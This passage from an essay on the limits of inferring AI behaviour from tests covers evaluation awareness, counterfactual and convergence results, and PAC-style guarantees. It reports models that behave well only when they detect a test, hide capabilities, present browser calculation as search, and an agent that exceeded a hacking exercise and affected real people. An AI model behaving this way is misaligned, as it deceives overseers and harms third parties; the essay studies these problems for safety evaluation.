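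Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. It complied fully when the context contained explicit signs of an evaluation and behaved differently when the context only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a system, but not that it does so when nobody intends it.

### How well do models recognise tests?

If a system's observations carry no information about whether it is in a test, each of its actions has the same probability in tests as in use. Santos-Grueiro bounds the difference when the observations do carry some information. Let *I* be that information, measured with natural logarithms and with test and use equally likely beforehand. The probability of any action then differs between test and use by at most √(2*I*). If the system reacts only to a single yes-or-no sign, the difference is at most the gap between how often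 the sign appears in tests and how often it appears in use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) supplies numbers to put into this bound. OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it again. It then asked models to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

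| Conversations | Share labelled as an evaluation | Largest difference from real use if the label were the only sign |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | none |
| Replayed from real use | 5.1% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Traditional tests | almost 100% | about 95 percentage points |

With traditional tests, the bound allows almost any difference in behaviour. The replayed conversations are far better, but there are two difficulties. The first is that the bound depends on everything the system can detect, while the label records only what the model reports when asked. If the label separates tests from use, the model can tell them apart, but it may also be able to when the label doesn't separate them.

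The second difficulty is that 0.3 percentage points is 300 cases in 100,000, which is a lot for a serious failure. OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents the calculation as a search. It occurred only about 35 times in 100,000 turns. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, had forecast 1.7 in 100,000. The forecasts were generally good. Among comparable types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got 7 right. But the method cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

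OpenAI also reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, citing work on two models from 2025, its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more recent Anthropic models. It draws on the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports readings taken from inside the model during audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

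This gap has already led to a disagreement. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a hacking exercise it had given Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better or may have recognised the test. Both explanations fit the good behaviour, but they imply different behaviour when there is no sign of a test.

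### Choices that nobody can repeat

The inquirer who looked for a safe action in every situation could go back and try another action. An agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account cannot return to the moment before, so "a warning would have prevented this" is a claim about something that did not happen. Such counterfactual claims are one step further from the data than claims about cause and effect.

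A log can leave cause and effect globally underdetermined. Suppose incidents occur in 1% of the sessions in which operators switched on a filter and in 5% of the others. The filter may prevent incidents, or it may do nothing and operators may switch it on for easy tasks. Both accounts can produce the same frequencies for ever, but an experiment that switches the filter on at random would distinguish them. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that once hidden common causes are possible, observational data alone never determine the causal model. They always do under strong enough assumptions, for example that there are no hidden common causes, every effect is linear and the random influences are not normally distributed.

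Experiments, in turn, may not settle counterfactual claims. Suppose that sessions come in two types that nobody can observe, each making up half of the total, and that two possible agents respond to a warning as follows:

| Type of session | Agent A, warned | Agent A, not warned | Agent B, warned | Agent B, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | deletes | deletes | deletes | refuses |
| second | refuses | refuses | refuses | deletes |

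If an experimenter warns the agent in randomly chosen sessions, either agent deletes the backup in half of the warned sessions and half of the others. She could repeat the experiment forever without finding out which agent she has. But in every session, agent B's choice depends on whether it is warned, while agent A would do the same thing either way. Ibeling and Icard use a model with agent B's structure to illustrate how a causal connection can be undetectable in experiments.

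Their main theorem is that such cases are typical. The causal models for which experimental data do determine the counterfactual probabilities form a meagre set, the topological sense of "negligible" that Belot used against Bayesians. A statistically verifiable hypothesis corresponds to an open set in the weak topology, and no meagre set of these models contains a nonempty open set. So no data can verify an assumption that would in general let an inquirer infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments. Observational data are the special case in which the experimenter changes nothing, so they cannot verify it either. These results hold even if the inquirer knows the time order of all the variables.

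### Claims about aims

Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has visible guardrails, but in use only half of the layouts have them. Three possible agents pass every test:

- One avoids lava with or without guardrails.
- One has learned to navigate by the guardrails and goes wrong without them.
- One wants the shortest route, and takes the safe path only where many guardrails suggest that it is in a test.

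The first agent behaves differently from the other two in a layout without guardrails. The second and third fail for different reasons, and a tester could investigate this by changing how much distance the shortcut saves, which should affect only the agent that aims for the shortest route. To that extent, a claim about an agent's aims is a claim about its dispositions, and testers can investigate it by creating the right conditions.

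Some differences between aims would remain undetectable even if a tester could produce every condition. Doubling all of an agent's rewards changes none of its choices, so no experiment on its behaviour could reveal the change. That difference is harmless, but the difference between valuing honesty and valuing approval is more serious. Systems with these two aims act alike wherever honest answers win approval, and training tends to reward both together. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Methods for inferring an agent's objectives from its choices typically assume that it acts the same way whether or not anyone is collecting data.

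### What METR accepted

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. The latter claim is about dispositions. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

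It offers four grounds for the claim about pervasive misalignment. One is Anthropic's assessment of the models themselves. The others are its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an argument about how it trained these models. This is reasonable when tests of a model cannot settle the question, but it depends on assumptions that connect one system to another.

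The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and no conclusions changed during Anthropic's review.

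METR's reason avoids much of the difficulty about aims, because a system that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one under any condition, whatever its aims. But the claim that it cannot also covers untried conditions. One success would refute it. A system that concealed an ability would fail the tests just like one that lacked it, so Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The argument from limited capability also gets weaker as models become more capable.

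### What an assumption can buy

A globally underdetermined claim can become a set of data streams if the inquirer assumes enough.

*Theorem.* Suppose a hypothesis is true in one world and false in another, and the two worlds produce the same data stream. Any background assumption that lets the data stream settle the hypothesis must exclude at least one of these worlds. If it excludes exactly one, no method can verify or refute the assumption, even in the limit.

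If the assumption allowed both worlds, the stream still would not settle the hypothesis. If it excludes exactly one, it is true in one world and false in another with the same stream, so it is globally underdetermined too.

"Someone will offer the system money" excludes both worlds, because it rules out every stream in which the offer never comes. It is an open claim, and a tester can make it true. "The system does in untested conditions what it does in tests" excludes just one of them. The table gives the class of several such assumptions:

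| Assumption | Class | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will produce the condition | open | no finite record |
| Staged conversations have exactly the same distribution as real ones | closed in the weak topology | a sign that appears more often in one kind than in the other |
| A replay shows what would have happened in the original session | globally underdetermined | an unchanged replay that turns out differently |
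| The system does in untested conditions what it does in tests | globally underdetermined | different behaviour, if the condition ever arises |
| A known internal pattern is present whenever the system treats a situation as a test | globally underdetermined | behaviour that depends on signs of a test although the pattern is absent |
| The log has no hidden common causes | globally underdetermined by the log | an experiment that contradicts the log |

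Most of these assumptions have consequences that an inquirer can test, even where no record could establish the assumption itself.

Software, unlike medicine, allows replay as a remedy. If the tester saved the agent's state and its random numbers just before it deleted the backup, she can run the session again with a warning and see whether it still deletes the backup. If the hidden type of the session is part of what she saved, she can tell from a single replay whether she has agent A or agent B. Her confidence in the replay comes mostly from knowing how computers work, which she could not have learned from behaviour alone.

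The saved state has to include everything that affects the outcome, including the web pages and files that agents use, which can change. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real environment. With a perfect environment, their largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. For coding agents, OpenAI used a second language model to imitate the tools. At first, a judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after OpenAI gave the imitating model access to the code and records of earlier tool use. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

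Readings from a model's internals also enlarge the data stream, because two systems that always behave the same may still have different readings. But researchers must interpret a reading, and Santos-Grueiro notes that they do not yet know how to show that an internal feature reflects lasting alignment instead of a habit tied to tests. They can check a reading against behaviour in cases where they already know the answer, such as systems they have trained to react to a particular sign. They can also weaken the internal pattern that accompanies the recognition of tests and observe what the system does. This approximates the condition "it does not think that this is a test", although the altered system may differ from the original in other ways.

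Monitoring real use avoids the problem of models recognising tests, at least for conditions that arise in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as a source of evidence alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. But monitoring detects a failure in deployment only when it happens, which is too late if the harm cannot be undone.

### Does a difference that never shows matter?

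An operationalist, who holds that a claim means no more than the observations that would test it, may object that a difference between two systems doesn't matter if it never shows in their behaviour. Two systems whose records stay identical forever do the same good and the same harm. On this view, people who care about harm should investigate the claim that the system never deletes a backup, and ignore what it would do for money.

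The objection is right about differences that could not show under any condition, such as doubled rewards. It is much weaker for differences that would show under conditions that may yet arise, because people have to make decisions before the record is complete. An engineer deciding whether to let a heavy lorry cross a bridge needs to know whether the bridge would hold. If she turns the lorry away because the bridge would collapse, the bridge may stand for another century and have the same record as a sound bridge that no heavy lorry ever crossed, even though its weakness was the reason for her decision.

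An operator deciding whether to give an agent control of a company's accounts is in the same position. She can also take the operationalist's advice and make sure the agent never gets control. She then relies on a claim about the record, which one breach would refute, and she doesn't need an opinion on what the agent would do with the money. But she also gives up any useful work the agent could have done with the accounts.

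## What is convergence worth if nobody knows when it has happened?

An operator who must decide today whether to give an agent control of a company's accounts cannot wait for the complete record. A method that is guaranteed to reach the right verdict eventually would still help her if she could tell when it had reached it.

### Stopping signals

Suppose a method decides a hypothesis H in the limit and also gives a signal at some stage on every possible data stream, but only when its current verdict is correct.

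*Theorem.* Such a method and bell exist exactly when H is decidable.

To prove this, suppose the inquirer gives no verdict until the bell rings. Her method is then infallible, so the data must entail any verdict it gives. The bell rings on every stream, so H is both verifiable and refutable. Conversely, if H is decidable, the inquirer can ring the bell as soon as the data entail H or rule it out.

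The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. An inquirer testing "all ravens are black" can be certain it is false after seeing a white raven, but if every raven is black, the inquirer can never be certain that it is true.

A signal that the inquirer may withdraw is no substitute for knowing that the method has converged. Suppose she requires only that, from some stage on, a lamp is lit exactly when the method has settled. A lamp that is always lit meets this condition, because the method does eventually settle, but she cannot use it to tell whether the method has settled yet.

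### Fixed deadlines

Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, distinguishes two kinds of convergence by the order of two quantifiers. A method converges uniformly if there is a number *n* such that, on every possible stream, the method is right from observation *n* onwards. It converges pointwise if every stream has such a number, which may differ from one stream to another. All the methods in the limit described so far converge pointwise.

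If a method converges uniformly, meaning by some fixed observation *n* whatever the data, the inquirer can announce convergence at observation *n*. An inquirer can sometimes tell when convergence has happened even though no such *n* can be fixed in advance. For yes/no data when every sequence is possible, however, a fixed *n* must exist, by the argument about endless paths in a tree (König's lemma).

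The argument fails if an observation can have infinitely many values. Suppose a laboratory first announces how many days its test will take, which can be any whole number, and the hypothesis is that the result will be positive. The hypothesis is decidable, because the result arrives on the announced day. But whatever deadline the inquirer sets before the announcement, the laboratory may announce a longer wait.

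A background assumption can also remove the deadline. Suppose an ornithologist assumes that a non-black raven will eventually appear, and asks whether the first one will be white. She will find out and know that she has, but there is no limit on how long the bird may take to appear. Her assumption excludes the endless stream of black ravens, and the argument for a deadline depends on that stream being possible.

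The table lists three standards that Lin ranks and adds a fourth, which requires a signal that convergence has happened. Each example meets the standard in its row but none of those above it.

| Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| Right by a fixed deadline | The first raven is black |
| Right eventually, with a bell | The first non-black raven is white, given that there will be one |
| Right eventually, and never gives up a true verdict | All ravens are black |
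| Right eventually | The number of flaws is even, given that it is finite |

### Carnap, Salmon and Keynes

Reichenbach defended estimating a probability by the observed frequency, arguing that this rule converges if any rule does. Carnap replied in 1945, in a passage that Genin quotes, that infinitely many other rules converge too. After three heads in three tosses, Reichenbach's rule gives heads a probability of 1 and Laplace's gives it 4/5. The two estimates approach each other as the tosses accumulate, but someone betting on the fourth toss needs to know which to use. Carnap wanted a way to find out which of two rules "has more chance of success".

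Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach, made the same point. Schulte illustrates it with a rule that gives heads a probability of 1 for the first 1,000 tosses, whatever happens, and then switches to the observed frequency. This rule converges whenever Reichenbach's does. In general, an inquirer can take any reliable method, change its answers to anything she likes on all data sequences shorter than some fixed length, such as a million observations, and still have a reliable method. Requiring only convergence therefore doesn't rule out any answer she might give now.

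In a 1923 complaint about economists, John Maynard Keynes accepted that doubling the quantity of money would probably double prices in the long run, but he thought the long run a misleading guide to current affairs, because "in the long run we are all dead". By his figures, the quantity of cash in Britain fell by about 14% between October 1920 and October 1922, while prices fell by a third, because people had started to hold more of their wealth as money. Carnap objected that the long run does not select a method, whereas Keynes's point is that even a correct statement about the long run may be useless for a decision now.

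In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon (1991) concluded that Reichenbach's defence succeeds with certain additional considerations, including a crucial one he found in Reichenbach's own writings. An earlier paper, *On Vindicating Induction*, adds two requirements to convergence: estimates must obey the basic arithmetic of probability, and they must not depend on the choice of vocabulary. Laplace's rule violates the second. After one black ball is drawn from an urn, the rule gives black a probability of 2/3 if the inquirer distinguishes black from non-black, but 1/2 if she distinguishes black, white and other colours. However, the earlier paper has to restrict the vocabulary to which its own preferred rule applies, because of Goodman's "grue".

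### What convergence rules out

Requiring convergence rules out some methods. One is a rule that predicts, after any number of green emeralds, that all the rest will be blue. If every emerald is green, the rule's prediction is always wrong. Carnap agreed that a rule that fails to converge is inferior to one that does.

Convergence is a weak test of a rule for someone with limited time. Suppose a rule follows the observed frequency for a million tosses and then always answers 1/2. It does not converge to the truth about a biased coin, but an inquirer who stops after a thousand tosses does just as well with it as with Reichenbach's rule. For her, convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good estimate. Lin replies that an endless stream represents what she would observe if the inquiry continued indefinitely, not the observations of an immortal inquirer. Convergence therefore describes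 how her rule would behave, which is a good reason to care about it if she does not know when her inquiry will end.

Impossibility results bear more directly on the short run. A method that is always right by some deadline also converges, so if no method converges, none can meet any deadline. For example, no way of watching a system is sure to converge to the right answer about whether it will eventually obey every shutdown request, so none can guarantee an operator the answer by the end of the year. Contrary to Keynes's complaint, a theorem about the limit settles a practical question in this case. The theorem applies only to inquirers with the same data and background assumptions, so it does not exclude a proof from the program's text, or a method that sometimes errs. A proof that some method converges, by contrast, implies nothing about how well the method will be doing on any particular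 date.

### Asking for more than convergence

Lin replies to Carnap that inquirers should meet the highest standard their problem allows. No method can decide by a fixed deadline whether all ravens are black, but a method can converge without ever giving up a true verdict. This standard, like the requirement to minimise mind changes, forbids answering "not all ravens are black" while every raven observed has been black. Lin compares the reasoning to that of a party guest who may drink or drive but not both, and so must not drink if she must drive. Similarly, a requirement that links early verdicts to later ones, combined with a requirement on the later ones, restricts what an inquirer may say now. Genin calls this a "middle path" between certainty, which would forbid induction, and bare convergence, which permits any verdict in the short run.

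As with the emeralds, the added requirement restricts what the inquirer may conclude, but not when. Suppose one ornithologist waits for 10 black ravens before she concludes that all ravens are black, and another waits for 20. If the fifteenth raven is white, only the first has to change her mind, and no sequence of observations makes the second change her mind more often than the first. Someone who waits for 30 does better than both, and so on without end. Schulte reports that an inquirer can avoid being outdone in this way only where the data are sure to entail the answer eventually. The same condition applies to minimising the worst-case time to the truth. Schulte's further goal of settling early, however, requires an answer from the start.

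Meeting these goals does not ensure that the ornithologist is right after any particular number of birds. A method can be as stable and fast as possible, and satisfy the Ockham theorems, but still be wrong because the first white raven is years away.

They also don't show an inquirer which rule has "more chance of success", but Carnap could not do this without further assumptions either. Genin points out that every comparison Carnap proposed depends on a prior. For a fair coin, Laplace's estimate after three tosses is on average closer to the truth than the observed frequency. For a coin with two heads, the observed frequency is right from the first toss, while Laplace's estimate after three tosses is 4/5. Which rule does better depends on the coin's bias, which the inquirer is trying to find out.

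Genin also defends convergence as a standard that inquirers can meet even when they cannot reach certainty or bound the chance of error. That is true, but what they can achieve depends on the question and the background assumptions. An inquirer who can assume random sampling and tolerate a small error often gets a much better guarantee.

### Guarantees that come with numbers

The philosopher Strevens notes that statistics typically offers a probability of finding the truth, or something close to it, that tends to one. This kind of guarantee also need not give a time by which the probability will be close to one, but some statistical guarantees do.

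The best known come from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose an inquirer has 1,000 candidate rules for recognising spam and assumes that one of them is always right. She receives correctly labelled messages, drawn independently from a single source, and chooses any rule that fits them all:

1. A rule that is wrong about more than 1% of messages fits one random message with probability below 0.99, and *m* messages with probability below 0.99^*m*.
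2. There are fewer than 1,000 such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all *m* messages is below 1,000 × 0.99^*m*.
3. With 986 messages, this is less than 5%.

After 986 messages, she can therefore be 95% confident that the rule she has chosen is wrong about at most 1% of messages from that source. She knows this number in advance, and it does not depend on which rule is right. With a million candidates, she needs only 1,673 messages. In general, (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/ε messages are enough to choose among *N* rules with a probability of at most δ that the chosen rule's error rate exceeds ε.

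Even if the list of rules is infinite, she can still tell when to accept one. She divides her 5% risk of accepting a bad rule among the rules, giving rule *i* the share 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), and accepts a rule only after it has fitted enough messages for its share. Rule 1 needs 368 messages and rule 1,000 needs 1,673. The right rule will eventually qualify if no other rule does first, so she is sure to accept one, and with 95% probability it is wrong about at most 1% of messages. She can't know in advance how long this will take, because she doesn't know how far down the list the right rule is.

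The theorem rules out only signals of convergence that are never wrong, and this one can be wrong. Gold's learner has to name exactly the right language, whatever the order of the examples. The spam inquirer accepts a rule that is nearly right on messages from the source she sampled, with a 5% risk of failure.

Tests that remain valid at any stopping time use the same freedom. If the tester who wants to show that a program's failure rate is below one in a million decides in advance how many failures to allow, she has to start again with a stricter test when the program exceeds that number. She can avoid this by betting imaginary money. She starts with £1 and, before each trial, stakes half of what she has on the program's success, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly one in a million. A success increases her money by about one part in two million, and a failure halves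 it. If the true rate is one in a million or more, the bets are fair or worse, so her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. She can therefore check after every trial and pass the program as soon as she has £20.

| Failures so far | Trials needed if she fixed this number in advance | Trials needed in the gambling test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 6.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 7.4 million |
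| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.8 million |

To be able to continue after a failure, she needs up to twice as many trials. If the true rate is below about 0.7 in a million, she is sure to reach £20 eventually, and with smaller stakes this would also hold for rates closer to one in a million. The test cannot show that a program is too unreliable, because her money may just dwindle.

### When the number is too large

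A bound on the number of examples needed for convergence can exist and still be too large to be useful. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Arenas and colleagues study how many examples an algorithm needs before it can always produce new strings of the target language. If there are finitely many candidate languages, some fixed number is enough for every target and every order of examples, and they examine how large that number has to be.

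The number of examples needed depends on how large a finite set of words the candidates can share. Take an alphabet of 20 letters. In one language, each odd-numbered letter occurs at most once in a word and each even-numbered letter at least once. The other language swaps the two conditions. A word belongs to both exactly when it contains every letter once, so they share 20! words, about 2.4 billion billion. An adversary can show all of these before any other word. The algorithm then has no safe output, because every new word is missing from at least one of the languages. No fewer examples are enough, even though both languages can be described in a few lines.

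For regular languages, the number of examples needed is doubly exponential in the number of candidates in the worst case. For context-free languages, which simple grammars generate, no program can compute a sufficient number of examples, even for two candidates. Arenas and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any program, two grammars that share exactly 2^*t* strings if the program halts after *t* steps. Anyone who could compute a sufficient number of examples would know how long to run the program before concluding that it never halts.

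These are worst cases. Someone reading ordinary words from one of the 20-letter languages would probably soon see one that repeats a letter, which would identify the language. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be feasible in practice if the languages models encounter have small finite overlaps.

### Learning by irreversible mistakes

The ornithologist's errors do not harm the ravens, but an agent that learns by acting can damage itself or its surroundings. For such an agent, a guarantee about the limit can be dangerous to rely on as well as uninformative.

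Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches with probability one the best available from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent that plans a bounded distance ahead can meet this standard.

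Suppose such an agent repeatedly has access to a lever, and each pull has a one in a thousand chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent must then keep pulling the lever:

1. Suppose that it pulls the lever 40 times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the forty-first pull and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. A program could simulate this environment, so the agent must become optimal there too.
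3. Without a forty-first pull, the two environments produce the same data and the agent behaves the same way in both. In the second, it then forgoes the maximum reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

The agent therefore pulls the lever infinitely often if it can. Its chance of surviving 5,000 pulls is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The same argument applies to anything the agent has endless opportunities to do. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability one, an asymptotically optimal agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction. They mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but could never find out because he was not willing to try.

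The definition does not count the disaster as a failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and no policy could do better once the agent is in an inescapable trap.

Much research on learning agents avoids the problem by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. Another response is to give up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, may stop exploring. In a simplified example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though that step may never come. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the second action will ever give a reward at 1 in 103, and it expects to lose more reward than it would gain by trying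 again. If the rewards would have started at step 500, the agent never finds out.

Cohen and colleagues propose a third kind of agent, Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and it consults the mentor less and less often. The mentor need not be an expert but must be someone who can be trusted not to cause the disaster. The performance guarantee is weaker than optimality, and it still holds only in the limit.

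### Acting before the limit

Suppose a developer releases an AI model and plans to withdraw it after the first serious incident. Like the bold ornithologist with the ravens, she accepts the claim "this model never causes a serious incident" until it is refuted. If the claim is false, the result is one incident and one withdrawal. That may be acceptable if she can repair the damage, for example by restoring a deleted backup from another copy. If she cannot, she learns of her error only through the harm she wanted to prevent, and changing her verdict only once does not reduce that harm.

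Before release, a developer can test the model in conditions where an incident does no damage, using a statistical test that bounds the failure rate at a stated confidence level. This works best for frequent, minor failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in a billion ends in catastrophe, the developer would need about three billion independent test sessions without one, under conditions that match real use. A model that barely met this standard and ran for a billion sessions a year would still cause about one catastrophe a year.

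When she cannot get a useful number, she can reduce what she loses if her verdict is wrong at the time she acts on it. She can release the model to a few users first, withhold powers whose misuse nobody could undo, or route its payments through a small program with a proven spending limit.

She still has to make a decision if she waits. If she refuses to release the model until the data entail that it will never cause an incident, she will never release it, just as the sceptic never says that all ravens are black. If she decides to release it after a fixed number of quiet days, she has to choose that number by weighing the harm from delay against the probability and harm of an incident. A proof that some method converges does not give her any of these quantities.
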